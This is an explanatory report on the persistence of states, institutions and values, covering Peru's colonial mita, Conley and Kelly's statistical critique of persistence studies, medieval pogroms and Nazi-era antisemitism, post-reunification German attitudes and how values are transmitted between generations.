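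The Soviet Union existed from 1922 to 1991, under a Communist Party that had seized power in 1917. It lasted around five times as long as the median modern autocracy. But its founders expected communism to spread across the world and the state to wither away once it was no longer needed. Another century of Soviet rule would still have fallen short of that ambition.

The regimes also ended differently. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany in a war it had started to build its empire, so the regime's ambition arguably shortened its life. The Soviet Union ended in 1991 without a foreign invasion. Hardliners attempted a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, it failed, and the leaders of the republics then dissolved the union.

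Other communist governments faced much of the same crisis. Geddes and colleagues count sixteen communist countries in 1988. Five soon ceased to exist as states, five became democracies, Afghanistan fell to warlords, and the old regime stayed in power in the other five. China's Communist Party has governed since 1949, longer than the Soviet party did.

### What ends states and regimes

Nobody has yet counted, on a large scale, the reasons premodern states ended. The version of Kemp's dataset that he describes includes dates but not causes, which he plans to add.

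*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a computer simulation of states in the Old World, comes closest to estimating what share of states collapsed from within and what share were annexed. About 30 per cent of the simulated states collapsed from within, as growing populations produced more would-be members of the elite than there were positions for them. Expanding neighbours annexed the rest. The largest simulated empires all collapsed internally, since few rivals were strong enough to invade them. Ciliberti, by contrast, concluded from a mathematical model that large empires are more likely to fall because of a rare outside shock, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. Both conclusions depend heavily on the models' assumptions, and neither can replace a count of real cases.

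*Conquest* is probably the cause that has changed most. It ended many premodern states, but Geddes and colleagues list foreign invasion as one of several ways modern autocracies fall, along with coups, uprisings, insurgencies, lost elections and rule changes by insiders. Their figure for the share of endings that involved force combines invasion with coups, uprisings and insurgencies, so it doesn't show the share due to conquest alone.

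*Succession* was a particular weakness of dynasties, which often fell apart in disputes over the throne or when the family lost power. In modern autocracies, only about 45 per cent of leadership changes since the Second World War also brought down the regime. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, for example, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the regime continued. In personalist regimes, however, leaders and regimes fall at similar rates.

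*Internal revolt* includes coups by insiders as well as popular uprisings. Most forced endings of modern autocracies were coups, popular uprisings or insurgencies. A fallen autocracy was more often followed immediately by a new autocracy than by a democracy, so a successful revolt often replaced the rulers without ending autocratic rule.

*Economic and environmental shocks* are the hardest to count, because they usually work through one of the other causes. Tim Kohler, one of Scheffer's co-authors, describes droughts and other catastrophes as triggers whose effect depends on a society's internal condition, in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. For example, before China's Ming dynasty fell in 1644, years of drought and famine had fed rebellions that the government could not afford to suppress. A rebel army took Beijing, the emperor hanged himself,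 and the Manchus then invaded from the northeast and founded the Qing dynasty. A historian could attribute the fall to environmental shock, fiscal crisis, revolt or conquest, and that choice would change the shares in any table of causes.

This also matters for whether AI could remove the causes of past change. A ruler safe from revolt might still be conquered, and a famine that no longer caused a rebellion could weaken the state in some other way.

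### What continued in China

The Qing kept much of the Ming government they had conquered, including its six central ministries and most of its legal code, and within two years they were holding civil service examinations for Chinese candidates. Kemp lists 1644 as the end of a state, but a magistrate in a distant county might have noticed mainly new rulers and an order to shave his forehead and wear a queue.

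In China, some political institutions far outlasted the emperors and dynasties that used them. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* finds that emperors' reigns between 221 BC and 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. Their dynasties lasted at most about 300 years. The civil service examinations lasted from around AD 600 until 1905, and the county, which the first emperor made a standard unit of government after 221 BC, is still one today.

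These institutions survived conquest partly because conquerors needed them. Foreign rulers could not tax China without literate officials who knew the land registers, and the examinations gave ambitious Chinese families a reason to serve a foreign dynasty. The Mongols, however, who conquered all of China in the thirteenth century, did without the examinations for decades and restored them only in the 1310s. They made one philosopher's interpretation of the Confucian classics the standard for candidates, and the Ming and Qing kept that standard for more than five centuries after Mongol rule ended.

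Ordinary life could continue even through a more complete collapse. Aeon's *The great myth of empire collapse* cites the archaeologist Guy Middleton's suggestion that the average person might not have noticed the fall of the Mesopotamian empires of Akkad and Ur. In such a case, the administration could disappear while farming, language and worship went on, the reverse of what happened to the inspectorate in the Sunday trading example.

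The Qing government abolished the Chinese examinations in 1905 because reformers wanted modern schools, not because China had been conquered. The dynasty fell seven years later.

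## Forced labour in colonial Peru, and whether persistence studies hold up

An institution's effects can outlast its abolition. From 1573 to 1812, Spain's colonial government in Peru and Bolivia ran the mita, a levy that forced men from indigenous communities to work in the mines. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell estimated that in 2001, nearly two centuries after the levy ended, households in districts once subject to it consumed about 25 per cent less than those in neighbouring districts.

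Dell's paper is among the best-known persistence studies, which statistically link a present outcome to an event or institution in the same place long ago. Such studies supply much of the quantitative evidence that past events can matter for centuries. Econometricians have since tested thirty of them, including Dell's, and found that the results of most could reflect chance resemblance between neighbouring places rather than an effect of history.

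### The levy and its boundary

Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, had the largest silver deposits in the Spanish Empire, and Huancavelica in Peru had the mercury needed to refine the silver. Free workers mined Potosí in the 1550s, but epidemics then killed so many people that labour became scarce and wages rose. The Crown wanted to restore silver production to its 1550s level, so in 1571 the viceroy, Francisco Toledo, commissioned an inventory of the mines to work out how many conscripts this would take.

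Over 200 communities had to keep one-seventh of their adult men at the mines, so each man was supposed to serve once every seven years. The quota was about 14,000 men at Potosí and 3,300 at Huancavelica. Some travelled up to 1,000 kilometres each way, for wages so far below subsistence that their home communities had to support them. A community that could not supply enough men had to pay for hired workers instead.

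Officials chose the communities by distance and altitude. Transport and enforcement cost more for distant villages, and the Spanish believed that only highlanders could survive hard labour at over 4,000 metres. The area under the levy did not change after 1578. Only communities inside its boundary sent men, and each sent the same share.

Dell used this boundary for a regression discontinuity design. The method assumes that other influences on living standards, such as climate and soil, change only gradually across the boundary, so a sudden jump there is an effect of the mita. Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where the climate also changes abruptly, so Dell studied only a stretch across the highlands of southern Peru with similar altitudes on both sides. She also left out Cusco, the relatively rich former Inca capital. Including it would have made the gap larger.

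The design would fail if the districts had differed before 1573. Just before the levy began, Spanish inspectors assessed how much tribute each district could pay, and Dell found no significant difference in these assessments across the boundary. The records cover only 65 districts within 50 kilometres of the boundary, but they are unusually good evidence, since most studies of this kind have no measure of prosperity from before the event.

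The consumption estimate comes from a 2001 household survey. Dell also used a 2005 census of the heights of schoolchildren aged six to nine. About 40 per cent of the region's children were stunted, meaning far below the normal height for their age, and she estimated that the mita had raised this rate by around 6 percentage points. The stunting estimate is based on much more data than the consumption estimate. Within 50 kilometres of the boundary, the census covered about 100,000 children in 185 districts, while the survey covered about 1,000 households in 52 districts.

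The exempt districts stand in for what the others would have been like without the mita, so the comparison measures the levy's contingency as well as its persistence. They are an imperfect stand-in because people fled to them. In a 1689 parish census, the ratio of men to women was 22 per cent lower in the mita districts than outside them. Dell acknowledges that this flight could explain part of the modern gap if the people who left were stronger or more skilled and passed those advantages on. Some of the gap would then reflect gains to the exempt districts as well as losses to the others.

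### How the levy could still matter

Dell's explanation starts with haciendas, large estates with a resident workforce. Spanish settlers built them up outside the mita area, but colonial policy discouraged them inside it, because a landowner who needed workers would resist sending them to the mines. In 1689 the average mita district had one hacienda, about 11 fewer than Dell estimates it would have had without the levy.

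When the mita ended, the state no longer needed to protect village land. Peru abolished communal land tenure in 1821 without giving the peasants enforceable titles. Aspiring landowners then took land in the former mita districts through the courts and by violence, and peasant rebellions and cattle rustling continued there into the twentieth century. In the exempt districts, large landowners had held secure property since the seventeenth century. They had reason to invest in roads and enough political influence to get the government to help pay for them.

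The government broke up the haciendas after 1969, but the roads remain, and paved ones reach 40 per cent of the exempt districts in the region, compared with 18 per cent of the mita districts. Farmers in the mita districts are also less likely to sell any of their produce. Dell estimates this difference at 7 to 22 percentage points, depending on how she controls for location.

Dell compares haciendas with the realistic alternative in colonial Peru, where the state exploited peasants directly and gave smallholders little protection. This doesn't show that haciendas were good for the people who worked on them. They might well have done worse than secure family farms, like those in parts of North America.

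Nobody intended the lasting poverty. Toledo wanted silver, and colonial officials protected village land partly to stop the indigenous population from collapsing. If Dell's account is right, the harm also depended on decisions made long after Toledo's death, such as Peru's failure to give peasants secure titles. The mita would then be a deliberate policy whose effects lasted more than 400 years, but it is little evidence that people can choose such effects in advance.

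### How persistence studies work

A persistence study usually compares places, such as countries, districts or villages. The researcher measures some feature of each place's past and some outcome today, then runs a regression to estimate how much the outcome differs between places with more and less of that feature, holding other measured differences fixed. One famous study links the death rates of early European settlers to the quality of modern institutions in former colonies. Another links the number of people slave traders took from each African country to that country's income today.

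Researchers judge whether an association could be due to chance by calculating a t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. If there is no real association, a t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 should appear only 5 per cent of the time, and researchers conventionally call such a result significant. Persistence studies often report values of 4 or 5, which seem far too large to be due to chance.

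However, the usual formula for the standard error is wrong for many maps. Many things vary steadily across a large region, as they do from north to south in Italy, and any two of them will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Nearby places also tend to resemble each other, which is called spatial autocorrelation. A hundred neighbouring villages may contain little more information than a few, but the formula treats them as a hundred independent cases and gives a standard error that is too small.

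### Thirty studies compared with noise

The economist Morgan Kelly's *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* (2021) compared twenty persistence studies with artificial data that had the same spatial patterns. Conley and Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024) extended the method to thirty studies from leading journals and was published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025.

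They began with an invented map of 250 towns. A computer gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value, generated independently of each other but so that nearby towns had similar values. In one example, regressing one on the other gave a t-statistic of 3.8, which by the usual formula should happen by chance about once in 10,000 times. When they repeated the exercise, 38 per cent of the regressions had a t-statistic above 2, 10 per cent had one of at least 3.8, and 8 per cent had one above 4, although the two variables were never related. Because neighbouring towns were so similar, all 250 gave only about as much information for estimating an average as twelve independent towns would.

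Conley and Kelly then took one leading regression from each published study and added simple controls for geographical trends. They used smooth functions of latitude and longitude for studies within one country or region, and distance from the equator and broad regions such as sub-Saharan Africa for worldwide studies. Ten of the thirty results were no longer significant at 5 per cent, even with the original standard errors.

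In the placebo test, they replaced the historical variable with noise of the same spatial structure and reran the regression many times. This shows how often noise predicts the outcome as well as the historical variable does. It also shows whether a study's standard errors are sound, because if they are, noise should be significant about 5 per cent of the time. In at least 20 of the 24 studies where they could run the test, noise was significant more than 10 per cent of the time. For a study of Jesuit missions and modern literacy in South America, the figure was nearly 60 per cent.

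They also kept the real historical variable and replaced the modern outcome with a geographical trend plus noise. For 14 of the 30 original regressions, they could not reject, at the 5 per cent level, the hypothesis that the real outcome was also just a geographical trend plus noise, with no effect of history.

Their corrected regression fits a flexible surface over the map to absorb broad geographical patterns, and it uses a stricter standard error. To calculate that error, they divide the map into a few large clusters, usually four, because the averages of large regions are nearly independent even where neighbouring towns are not. With four clusters, a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 to be significant at 5 per cent.

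After this correction, two of the thirty studies were significant at 5 per cent and two more at 10 per cent. The two significant at 5 per cent link the Spanish Inquisition to local incomes today, and the punishment of tricksters in folk tales to trust between people. The other two link an unstable ancestral climate to a weaker attachment to tradition, and medieval pogroms to votes for the Nazis. The table gives p-values for some of the thirty. A p-value is the probability of finding an association at least as strong as the one observed if no real association exists, so 0.05 corresponds to significance at 5 per cent.

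| Historical feature and modern outcome | Original | Simple trend added | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mita and household consumption in Peru | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Settler deaths and property rights | below 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Slave exports and income in Africa | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Use of the plough and women's employment | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Inquisition and income in Spain | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |
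| Folk tales and trust | 0.004 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |

Thorstad's example of a very long-lived effect, the plough, is among those that lose significance.

If none of the thirty relationships were real, chance would make one or two of them significant at 5 per cent and about three at 10 per cent. The actual counts are two and four, so as a group these well-known results look much like noise. But 25 of the 30 p-values are below 0.5, where chance would put only about 15. Some of the effects may therefore be real but measured too imprecisely to be significant. Journals rarely publish weak associations, which could also produce this pattern, and we can't tell from the corrected figures alone which explanation is right.

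Conley and Kelly say they are not disproving any individual study. A result that loses significance may still be true, because the available places may be too few and too alike to measure it. They tested only one regression from each paper, and their method may be stricter than necessary for some papers. In their view, the legacies of history could be overwhelming or trivial, and the existing data aren't enough to tell which.

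### Whether the boundary protects the Peruvian result

Conley and Kelly tested only the mita study's result for household consumption. They could not run the placebo test, because their artificial noise varies continuously while a district was either in the mita or out of it. The corrected p-value of 0.19 depends on how many clusters they divide the map into, and an appendix gives values from 0.06 to 0.19 for three, four and five clusters.

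Dell had already reported much of this weakness. When she controlled for latitude and longitude, the estimated effect on consumption stayed about as large, but in most versions it was no longer statistically significant. She attributed this to the small number of districts in the survey. She also gave a reason to distrust very flexible controls for location, which is that a formula with as many terms as observations fits the data perfectly and leaves nothing for the boundary to explain, however large the mita's real effect. Conley and Kelly's surface for Peru has only four terms, so this objection applies only weakly to it.

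The effect on stunting held up better, staying significant at least at the 10 per cent level in most of the versions that include latitude and longitude. However, Dell's standard errors allow for similarity among children in the same district but not between neighbouring districts, and Conley and Kelly find that such small clusters are generally unreliable. No one has yet run their test on the stunting result, so we don't know whether it would pass.

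Comparing districts close to a boundary removes part of the problem. A gradual trend across a country changes little over 50 kilometres, so it is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the mita. But neighbouring districts still resemble each other. If one fertile valley happens to lie just outside the line, a dozen prosperous districts in it may count as a dozen separate pieces of evidence. Conley and Kelly suspect that modern causal methods, when applied to geographical data, can overstate their precision even if the comparison is valid, but they leave the question to future research.

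Agüero and Campanario (2023), in *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, later combined Peru's household surveys from 2001 to 2019, giving them 25 times as many households as Dell had and about three times as many districts within 50 kilometres of the boundary. They found a gap in consumption of around 30 per cent, which was statistically significant even with controls for latitude and longitude. This suggests that Dell was right to blame the small survey for her imprecise estimate. But they too allowed only for similarities among households within a district, not across neighbouring ones. Interviewing more households makes each district's average more precise but doesn't add any more boundary, so a valley that is richer or poorer for unrelated reasons could still bias their estimate, as it could have biased Dell's.

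Other researchers have found effects at the same boundary, including lower sales among firms inside it. These findings do not independently confirm the original result, because any other difference across the boundary would affect all of them. Agüero and Campanario describe a 2022 working paper in which Leticia Arroyo Abad and Noel Maurer reached a different result by comparing indigenous settlements in Peru that had been subject to forced labour with others that had not. Literacy did not differ between the two groups in 1876 or 2007, and indigenous people in the mita settlements owned more of the land in the late colonial period and afterwards.

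The evidence is strongest for the early part of Dell's account. The difference in haciendas in 1689 was more than five times its standard error, it remained large with controls for latitude and longitude, and the Crown's labour policy directly explains it. The link from those estates to incomes today is much less certain. A lasting effect of the mita is plausible, but its size is not well established.

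### How large the effects are

A significance test does not show whether an effect is large enough to matter. For his 2021 review, Sevilla repeated and extended the analyses in seven studies that MacAskill was considering citing in a book. On average, a difference of one standard deviation in the historical variable went with a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) For estimates from natural experiments, which are better evidence of cause and effect, the average was 0.11.

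An effect of 0.11 is small. If that figure captured the whole effect, the historical event would account for only about 1 per cent of the variance in the modern outcome. Sevilla concluded that the papers together give moderate evidence of long-term effects, but warned that spatial autocorrelation could have produced some of the correlations. Conley and Kelly later included five of the seven papers among their thirty, and of those five only the pogrom study was significant even at the 10 per cent level.

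One of these studies, by Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, found lower trust today among Africans whose ancestors lived where slave traders took more people. Kelly objected that the result disappeared without the respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria. Sevilla at first shared this concern but dropped it after noticing that these countries supplied about a quarter of the sample, which is too much to dismiss as outliers. Conley and Kelly kept those respondents and added controls for three areas around the main cities of western Nigeria. The result had survived the simple trend controls, but with these additions and the full correction its p-value was 0.58.

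These averages can't serve as a base rate for how often past events have lasting effects, because MacAskill's shortlist was not a random sample of historical events and researchers seldom write papers about colonial boundaries that made no difference. The papers also contain almost no evidence on how long people can make an intended change last, since the slave traders, ploughing farmers and medieval mobs in these studies were not trying to bring about the modern outcomes.

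### What happens between two dates

Suppose the mita's effect on consumption in 2001 really was 25 per cent. The effect might have been 25 per cent since 1812. It might have been 48 per cent in 1812 and have halved every 200 years. Or it might have been close to zero until the twentieth century, when lorries made roads valuable. All three histories fit the 2001 figure, but they lead to different expectations for 2401. If the past pattern continued, the effect would be 25 per cent in the first case and about 6 per cent in the second. In the third, it would depend on whether roads still mattered.

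A study that compares one past date with today therefore can't estimate a half-life, because that requires measuring the same effect at several ages. It can also find a correlation between 1600 and 2000 but miss a complete break in 1800. In their literature review, *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021) call this leap across the centuries the compression of history. They think persistence studies have produced profound insights, but criticise some of the best-known ones for vague mechanisms, poor use of historical sources and neglect of geography. They also complain that researchers overlook "anti-persistence", cases where institutions changed.

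Dell's study is less open to this criticism than most because she measured several outcomes in the intervening years. The mita lowered the share of the rural population living on haciendas by an estimated 20 percentage points in about 1845, and by around 12 in 1940. In 1876, literacy was about 2 points lower in the mita districts, in a region where fewer than 4 per cent of people could read or write. By 2001, when nearly all children went to school, there was only weak evidence of any difference in schooling. So the effects on land and education seem to have shrunk while a gap in living standards remained, probably because differences in roads sustained it.

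Agüero and Campanario tracked the gap in living standards. They conclude that it has worsened since 2001, but their yearly estimates fluctuate around 30 per cent, with overlapping margins of error. The gap grew more clearly in money terms, as everyone became richer. They also cannot rule out slow fading. With a half-life of 200 years, a gap of 30 per cent would fall only to about 28 per cent over the 18 years they studied, far too little for their data to detect.

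Agüero and Campanario did find signs of change at the bottom of the income scale. Peru introduced cash payments for poor families in 2005 and a pension for poor old people a few years later, and households in the former mita districts are more likely to receive them. From 2013, the two sides of the mita boundary no longer differed detectably in extreme poverty. They credit the payments, though a gap in percentage points also tends to shrink when poverty is falling everywhere. The income gap was also not statistically significant among households headed by someone born in the 1990s. If the payments did help, governments can reduce a very old effect without knowing how it began.

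Some effects appear to come and go. The Broadstreet blog post *Time-varying persistence* collects several examples, including one from its author's research with Hans-Joachim Voth. During the Second World War, German troops massacred the inhabitants of some Greek villages. For decades afterwards, car sales in the affected areas showed no sign of hostility to Germany. When Germany insisted on austerity during the Greek debt crisis, sales of German cars fell more in those areas than elsewhere.

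The parts of Ukraine that suffered most in Stalin's famine were the most opposed to Moscow when Moscow was weak, early in the Second World War and again around the Soviet collapse. Between 1946 and 1958 they were less anti-Russian than other parts. The researchers argue that repression creates enemies, who stay quiet as long as the state could repress them again. Ottoman armies pillaged Austrian towns in 1529 and 1683, but this had no lasting effect on attitudes to Muslims until far-right politicians began to campaign on it in recent years.

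These are also statistical studies of places, and some may not survive a test like Conley and Kelly's. The post cites as an early example a famous finding that the colonies with the densest populations in 1500 became the poorest by the late twentieth century. That finding did not survive, and its corrected p-value is 0.80. If the Greek finding is sound, however, a researcher who looked at car sales in 2005 would have concluded that the massacres no longer mattered, and would have been wrong within a few years.

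## Attitudes in Germany: medieval antisemitism and forty years of communism

If Peru's forced-labour levy still has effects, they come through roads and land titles, which stay in place whatever people think of them, whereas values last only if each generation learns them. MacAskill's argument depends more on whether values last than on whether regimes do, and Germany provides two very different tests. In some towns, hatred of Jews seems to have passed down for nearly 600 years without anyone planning it. In East Germany, a communist government spent forty years trying to change its citizens' outlook.

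### Pogroms in 1349 and antisemitism in the 1920s and 1930s

When the Black Death reached Germany, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them in most towns that had a Jewish community. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Voigtländer and Voth asked whether the towns where this happened were still more antisemitic in the twentieth century. They compiled records for 325 towns that had Jewish residents in both the fourteenth century and the 1920s. Of these, 235 had a pogrom between 1348 and 1350.

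| Measure | No medieval pogrom | Medieval pogrom |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a violent attack on Jews in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Vote for the German People's Freedom Party, 1924 | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| Vote for the Nazi Party, 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Letters to *Der Stürmer* per 10,000 people, 1935–38 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Synagogues damaged or destroyed, November 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |
| Deportations per 100 Jewish residents | 24.2 | 35.6 |

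The German People's Freedom Party took much of the Nazi vote in 1924, when the Nazi Party was banned. *Der Stürmer* was the most anti-Jewish of the Nazi newspapers, and its readers often wrote in to denounce people who were still friendly with Jews. In 1935 a schoolgirl in Hamburg complained about classmates who walked arm in arm with their Jewish friends.

All six differences are in the same direction, but the most striking one depends on a small number of attacks. The records show 19 attacks in the 1920s among the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom, and one among the 88 towns without. One more attack in the second group would have halved the ratio between the two groups' attack rates. If the towns were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven a little over 1 per cent of the time.

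Voigtländer and Voth also combined the six measures into one index. After controls for population and religion, towns with a medieval pogrom scored 0.29 standard deviations higher, which corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation between towns. So a town's behaviour in 1349 is a poor guide to its behaviour under the Nazis, even if the average difference is real. The index also probably does not measure a single attitude. Deportations and attacks on synagogues are almost uncorrelated with the other four measures, perhaps because the Nazi leadership directed much of both centrally.

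Pogroms may have been more common in regions that later turned antisemitic for other reasons. Voigtländer and Voth therefore compared each pogrom town with the two nearest towns that had Jewish residents but no pogrom, typically about 20 miles away, and the differences remained. For example, the Nazis won 8.1 per cent of the 1928 vote in Wertheim, which had had a pogrom, and 1.6 per cent in Königheim, just over six miles away, which had not. Neighbouring towns can still share unmeasured influences, and the link with the Nazi vote was significant only at the 10 per cent level under Conley and Kelly's stricter test.

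The towns with a violent past were not more right-wing in general. In 1924 their vote share for the German National People's Party, a nationalist party that had recently expelled some of its loudest antisemites, was about 2.7 percentage points lower. They also did not vote significantly more for the Communists, as they might have if they had been drawn to extremes in general.

Arroyo Abad and Maurer's complaint that persistence studies skip the intervening centuries applies less here than usual. Before the plague, towns that had a pogrom in 1349 had attacked their Jews about one and a half times as often as the other towns. About thirteen of them displayed a *Judensau*, a sculpture of Jews in obscene contact with a pig, and none of the other towns did. During the anti-Jewish riots of 1819, attacks occurred in about 14 of the 235 towns with a 1349 pogrom and one of the 90 without one. For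 much of the time there were hardly any Jews to attack, since Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in numbers until the seventeenth century.

The earlier attacks also limit what the study can show about contingency. Voigtländer and Voth treat the pogroms as a sign of existing hostility, not its cause. In Strasbourg the city council tried to protect the Jews, but by one disputed account a mob led by the butchers' and tanners' guilds deposed it, and the new council had the Jews burned. If the old council had stayed in power, the records would list no pogrom in Strasbourg, yet the guildsmen would have been just as hostile and might have taught their children the same things. The finding is evidence that an attitude lasted, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether a different decision in 1349 would have changed anything in 1928.

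### Where the medieval link disappeared

In the cities of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading cities in northern Germany, medieval pogroms did not predict twentieth-century antisemitism. The link was weaker in southern towns with signs of an open, commercial past, such as a market charter or a navigable river, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Hamburg, Berlin and Essen grew mainly through the arrival of outsiders who had not learned the local hatred of Jews.

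Trade may have worked in the same way, by bringing people in, and it may also have made hostility to strangers bad for business. The southern trading towns were on average no less antisemitic than other southern towns, so commerce seems to have weakened the link between medieval and later antisemitism without making the towns more tolerant. But the link was no stronger in towns in rugged country or far from any larger city than elsewhere, which does not fit well with an explanation based on contact with outsiders.

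The link also depended on political conditions. Antisemitic parties won significant shares of the vote in the 1890s and had almost disappeared by 1914, but antisemitism revived after Germany's defeat in the First World War. By the 1933 election, the Nazi vote no longer followed the medieval pattern, because the party had toned down its antisemitism and was winning millions of voters with economic complaints. Voigtländer and Voth therefore reject the idea that inherited local hatred brought Hitler to power.

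### East and West Germans after 1990

The East German state taught socialism in schools, ran most of the economy and took responsibility for jobs, pensions and care. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared how much eastern and western Germans surveyed after reunification in 1990 thought the state should do. Easterners wanted more state intervention, and the difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism the longest. In the 2005 version of the paper, the east-west difference remained after controls for economic incentives, which matter because easterners were poorer and had more to gain from redistribution. The NBER, the economists' research network that issued that version, describes easterners as "much more pro-state than West Germans" in its summary, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*.

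The gap was already shrinking. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would close completely in one to two generations. If a generation is 20 to 30 years, it would close between the late 2020s and the late 2060s.

In *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023), Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar found that easterners still had stronger preferences for redistribution 27 years after reunification. Attitudes in the east and west had continued to converge, but more and more slowly. The earliest date in the original forecast had not arrived when they took their measurements, so the forecast has not failed, but the lower end of its range now looks optimistic. The slowdown doesn't show that convergence will stop, because a gap with a constant half-life also closes by less each year.

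They found signs of the same difference among Germans born after reunification and took this as evidence that families passed it on. But the young easterners had grown up in a poorer region with its own grievances, so some may have come to share their parents' opinions through their own experience.

Only part of what the regime had tried to teach survived. In March 1990, in their first free election, East Germans voted heavily for parties that wanted rapid reunification with the capitalist West. They gave up one-party rule and the planned economy but continued to expect a lot from the state. That expectation was easy to keep because West Germany also had a large welfare state, and people could openly want a larger one. The expectation may have come from schooling or from forty years of relying on the state for work and security, and the two are hard to separate using surveys taken after 1990.

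### Whether communism caused the difference

Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) argue in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* that the border did not divide a uniform country at random, as these comparisons assume. Before the Second World War, the regions that became East Germany already had a larger working class, more women in paid work and lower church attendance. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two sides differently. Finally, about a fifth of the eastern population left for the West before East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who left differed systematically from those who stayed.

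The departures alone could have produced a gap. Suppose half the people in a region favour a large state and half oppose it, and a fifth of the population then leaves, all of them opponents. Supporters now make up 62.5 per cent of those who remain, although nobody has changed their mind. Real emigration was less one-sided, but any tendency in that direction would make communism seem to have changed more minds than it did.

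The age pattern is some evidence that the regime had an effect, since people who had lived under it longer differed more from westerners of the same age. It is not conclusive, because the oldest easterners had also grown up closest to the pre-war differences. If part of the gap is older than the East German state, the gap has lasted longer and depended less on communism than it would have if forty years of communist rule had created all of it.

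The Chinese Communist Party used harsher methods than teaching. After 1949 it took land from landlords and rich peasants, and during the Cultural Revolution it closed schools and universities and kept people from such families from advancing. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020), Alesina and four co-authors found that these measures worked at first, as the children of the old elite were no better off than their contemporaries. But the grandchildren earn about 16 per cent more than people from other families and have spent longer in education.

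The families had lost their land, so they must have passed on their advantage in some other way. Alesina and his colleagues found that the grandchildren were more individualistic, more favorable to markets and more likely to credit success to hard work, and that kinship networks had survived. Families could have passed down reading habits, family connections and a belief in effort all at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. An unusually determined state suppressed the advantage for one generation, but the advantage returned in the next.

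### How values pass from one generation to the next

Researchers distinguish three ways that values are passed on, according to *Sticky Traditions*, Giuliano's (2026) review of the economics of cultural norms. Children learn values from their parents (vertical transmission), from their peers (horizontal transmission), and from teachers, clergy, politicians and other influential adults (oblique transmission). Governments can control oblique transmission most easily.

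A survey of Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin deported to Central Asia in 1944, gives direct evidence on the role of parents. Noam Lupu and Leonid Peisakhin interviewed three generations in 300 families. Charnysh's *What Explains Cultural Transmission across Generations?* reports that they found correlations within families of 30 to 50 per cent in how attached people felt to the group, how much they saw themselves as victims and how threatened they felt. Families that talked about the deportation passed on more of these attitudes. Some of the resemblance between parents and children may be genetic, though genes seem to matter little for trust in strangers.

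Peers are harder to study because parents choose where their children grow up. Charnysh and Peisakhin studied a case where chance largely decided this. After the Second World War, Poland moved people from land it had lost to Ukraine into villages it had gained from Germany. The resettlement was so disorganised that some families ended up in villages full of people from their old region, while similar families became a small minority elsewhere. Decades later, descendants in the first kind of village were more religious, more patriotic and more likely to vote than descendants in the second. The first group resembled Poles just across the border from the old region, who had never moved.

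Giuliano cites a study of a new school curriculum that the Chinese government introduced to shape young people's politics. Students who used it became more sceptical of free markets and democracy, and trusted officials more. Government pressure can also backfire. When some American states banned German from schools after the First World War, German Americans became more likely to marry each other and to give their children German names. In one influential model, parents work harder to pass on a value when children won't learn it outside the home, so minorities keep their values under pressure. Sometimes they do so in secret, as Jewish families did in Spain while behaving as Christians in public.

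Even so, values do fade, and a changing environment seems to speed this up. Copying one's elders makes less sense when conditions have changed since their time. Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this with climate records going back to the year 500. People whose ancestors lived through larger swings in climate from one generation to the next attach less importance to tradition today. In the United States, the children of immigrants from such places are less likely to speak the family's language at home or to marry within their group. This is another of the four results that passed Conley and Kelly's test at the 10 per cent level, so there is some evidence for it, but the evidence is weak.

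A custom can also fade when it loses its purpose. In some Indonesian ethnic groups, daughters traditionally stay with their parents after marriage and look after them. When the government introduced pensions, parents in these groups invested less in their daughters' schooling, and the daughters became less likely to follow the custom, all within one generation.

Norms that people only appear to agree with may change the fastest, even though they can look firmly rooted. Most of the young married men in a Saudi experiment privately approved of women working outside the home but underestimated how many of their neighbours did too. Researchers told some of the men the true figure. Within five months, 16 per cent of these men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives.

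### Which values last longest

Immigrant families can show how fast different values change, since the descendants live among people who were mostly raised with other values. Francesco Giavazzi, Ivan Petkov and Fabio Schiantarelli used American survey data on four generations of these families, in a study described by both Charnysh and Giuliano. Views about whether other people are fair, helpful and trustworthy moved fastest towards the American norm. Views on politics, the role of government, sexual morality and abortion moved slowest, and religious attitudes were the next slowest. Attitudes to women's roles fell in between, and changed faster for jobs than for political office.

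Giavazzi and his co-authors think the difference depends on how much an unusual attitude disrupts daily life. Someone who trusts strangers much less than the neighbours do will regularly miss out on friendships and business. An unusual belief about abortion seldom causes such problems, and giving it up might cause trouble at home. Still, even trust can take generations to change. Another study that Giuliano reviews found that the great-grandchildren of immigrants still showed traces of the level of trust in their ancestors' country, though the traces weakened with each generation.

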